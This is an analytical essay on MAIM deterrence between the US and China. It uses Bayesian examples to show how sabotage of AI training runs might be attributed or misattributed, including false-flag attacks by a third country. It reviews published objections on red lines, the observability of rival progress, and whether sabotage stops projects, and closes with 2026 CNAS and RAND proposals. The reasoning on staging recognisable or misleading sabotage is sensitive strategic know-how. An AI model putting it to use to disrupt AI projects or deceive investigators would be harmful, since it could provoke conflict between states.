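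A saboteur could send a message through a pattern of failures alone. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's new training runs fail on the first day by accident. If three attempts in a row fail on the day the laboratory switches to fully automated research, accidents alone would produce that result only once in 1,000 times. Officials who had given sabotage a 1 in 20 chance beforehand would now be about 98% sure of it, assuming that a saboteur would have hit all three. They would also know from the timing which activity to stop.

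But the same bug can crash all three attempts, and a laboratory is most likely to run into new bugs when it first tries a new method. Accidental failures would therefore tend to occur in the same place as failures meant as a warning. The saboteur also has to keep its access through three investigations, each probably more thorough than the last.

### Two hypothetical crises

In a hypothetical crisis, American and Chinese warships are in a standoff near Taiwan, and China has said publicly that it will disrupt any attempt at recursive self-improvement by AI. An American company's largest training run then collapses because of defective chips, but the company doesn't yet know the cause.

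Because of the crisis and the Chinese threat, American officials start from a 1 in 20 chance of sabotage. The suspicious loss curve from the earlier example therefore raises their estimate to 30%, instead of 0.8%. China's attempt at deterrence has made an ordinary failure look far more like an attack. Tracing a bad chip can take days, and the officials may feel they have only hours. Some will argue that a 30% chance of sabotage justifies a limited response, such as disabling the cooling at a Chinese data centre.

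China's leaders know they ordered nothing, but they have to check that none of their agencies acted alone. They deny responsibility, as a guilty government would. If the United States attacks the data centre anyway, they may see the accusation as a pretext. They may also conclude that Washington is about to attempt a recursion and wants China's project out of the way, since under MAIM each side should expect the other to bid for dominance. Either belief would push them to respond more forcefully.

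Washington could calm the crisis by sharing its records of the defective chips, but it would hesitate because they would reveal how far the project had got. Washington could also mistake the accident for a Chinese warning and halt a project that nobody had attacked. China would then have a reason to claim credit for future accidents.

In a second hypothetical case, a country without a leading AI laboratory sabotages an American training run, hoping that the United States will blame China and that the two will damage each other's projects. It rents a Chinese proxy network and reuses code from known Chinese operations. Unlike most saboteurs, it wants investigators to find the attack, so it leaves plenty of evidence.

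Say that American analysts have only these two suspects and consider China eight times as likely to attack the company. They expect to find such obvious Chinese traces in 30% of real Chinese attacks, because a careful agency removes them, and in 90% of attacks by the third country. The odds against China are then

(8 × 0.3) to (1 × 0.9) = 2.4 to 0.9

or about 73%. That is enough for a government that has to be 70% sure before it retaliates, and China is innocent.

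The analysts were right to be suspicious of evidence that was so easy to find, but MAIM makes such evidence harder to interpret, because a state sending a warning also leaves traces on purpose. If recognisable sabotage became a normal way for China to communicate, the analysts would have to raise their 30% estimate, which would make them more confident in the wrong answer.

China may suspect that the United States staged the attack. If Chinese intelligence knows who was responsible, handing over the proof could expose its sources, and American officials might not believe it. A habit of privately claiming responsibility for warning attacks would help. If China had always done so, and American officials expected it to nine times in ten, its silence would cut their confidence that it was responsible from 73% to about 21%. In the standoff near Taiwan, silence would likewise suggest an accident.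 But once the United States relied on this habit, China could sabotage a training run, say nothing and escape suspicion.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of deception by third parties and of attacks that nobody notices. A government could enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win a war.

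A defender of MAIM could reply that the danger of such mistakes itself deters. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies to the AI race what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can raise the risk that one gets lit by accident. Similarly, two governments might avoid a recursion because they fear how an unexplained failure would end. But the threat endangers the state that makes it as much as its rival, and it can't work on leaders who don't see the danger.

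### Seeing what a rival is building

Many published objections to MAIM concern a different uncertainty. A state has to know what a project is doing before it can threaten it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both must know where the line is.

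Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets these conditions. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. If the red line is recursive self-improvement itself, rivals may have very little time to respond. An earlier red line would prohibit ordinary work, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too.

Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need those inspections to see whether anyone has crossed the line. He would draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to monitor, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres.

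In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why intelligence services may misjudge a rival's progress. Counts of chips and data centres can miss better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. The work may be spread over many laboratories. Finally, spying to monitor a project is hard to tell from spying to steal it, so monitoring can raise tensions.

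Arnold fears that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and sabotage it. Arnold also fears they might overlook a new model design and respond too late. If each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence, both have a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line, which a rival would cross by using a huge fleet of AI systems to build the next generation without human help. They say most projections give this process months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that the line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. They answer that poor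 visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections and other checks.

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could go from automating 80% of its research to 95% without any outward sign. The reply on visibility is fair if the alternative is an unmanaged race, but it doesn't show that a state can act on a threat when it can't tell whether the condition for acting has been met.

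Abecassis's and Arnold's objections would remain even with perfect attribution, because a state could identify every saboteur and still misjudge a rival's research. Even perfect inspections wouldn't show who had damaged a training run. Wildeford and Delaney raise attribution directly, arguing that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and that an autonomous swarm of attackers might have no clear operator to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs no attribution. That answer fits sabotage meant only to delay a project better than sabotage meant as a warning.

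### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A third group of objections would hold even if each side could see everything. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. It could also threaten massive retaliation against any attempt at sabotage, which might deter the saboteur instead. Abecassis adds that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy. In tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though he admits the sample is small.

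A delay may not deter a government that values success highly enough. If a project costs $100 billion and its government values success at $2 trillion, it will give up only if the chance of success falls below 5%. Sabotage that cuts the chance from 60% to 20% would do great damage without changing the decision. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, whose commentary Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

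Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the projects are exposed. The largest data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid the most severe threats. If it pressed on, its opponents would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

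These are good reasons to think that sabotage would slow a project, but weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage would produce restraint. Abecassis's players ended up with two slower races rather than restraint. A state that is behind might still value the delay as time to catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, MAIM would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Tamper-evident logs, signed code and independent reviews would help a developer recognise sabotage but also make it harder to carry out.

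Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a laboratory followed this advice, a resentful employee or a third country trying to start a conflict could exploit the same weaknesses as a rival government with limited aims.

### Proposals in 2026

Mainstream policy researchers have since taken up the idea. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, as saying that cyberattacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. His claim about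 cyberattacks is most plausible if China mistakes the damage for an accident, but then the attack would not serve as a warning.

CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. That weakens the motive for sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They think either country might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

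Two proposals from the research institute RAND would make a rival's success less frightening instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A government that expects to withstand a rival's lead has less reason to sabotage a project it can't see clearly, and it can wait for its engineers to investigate when one of its own training runs fails.
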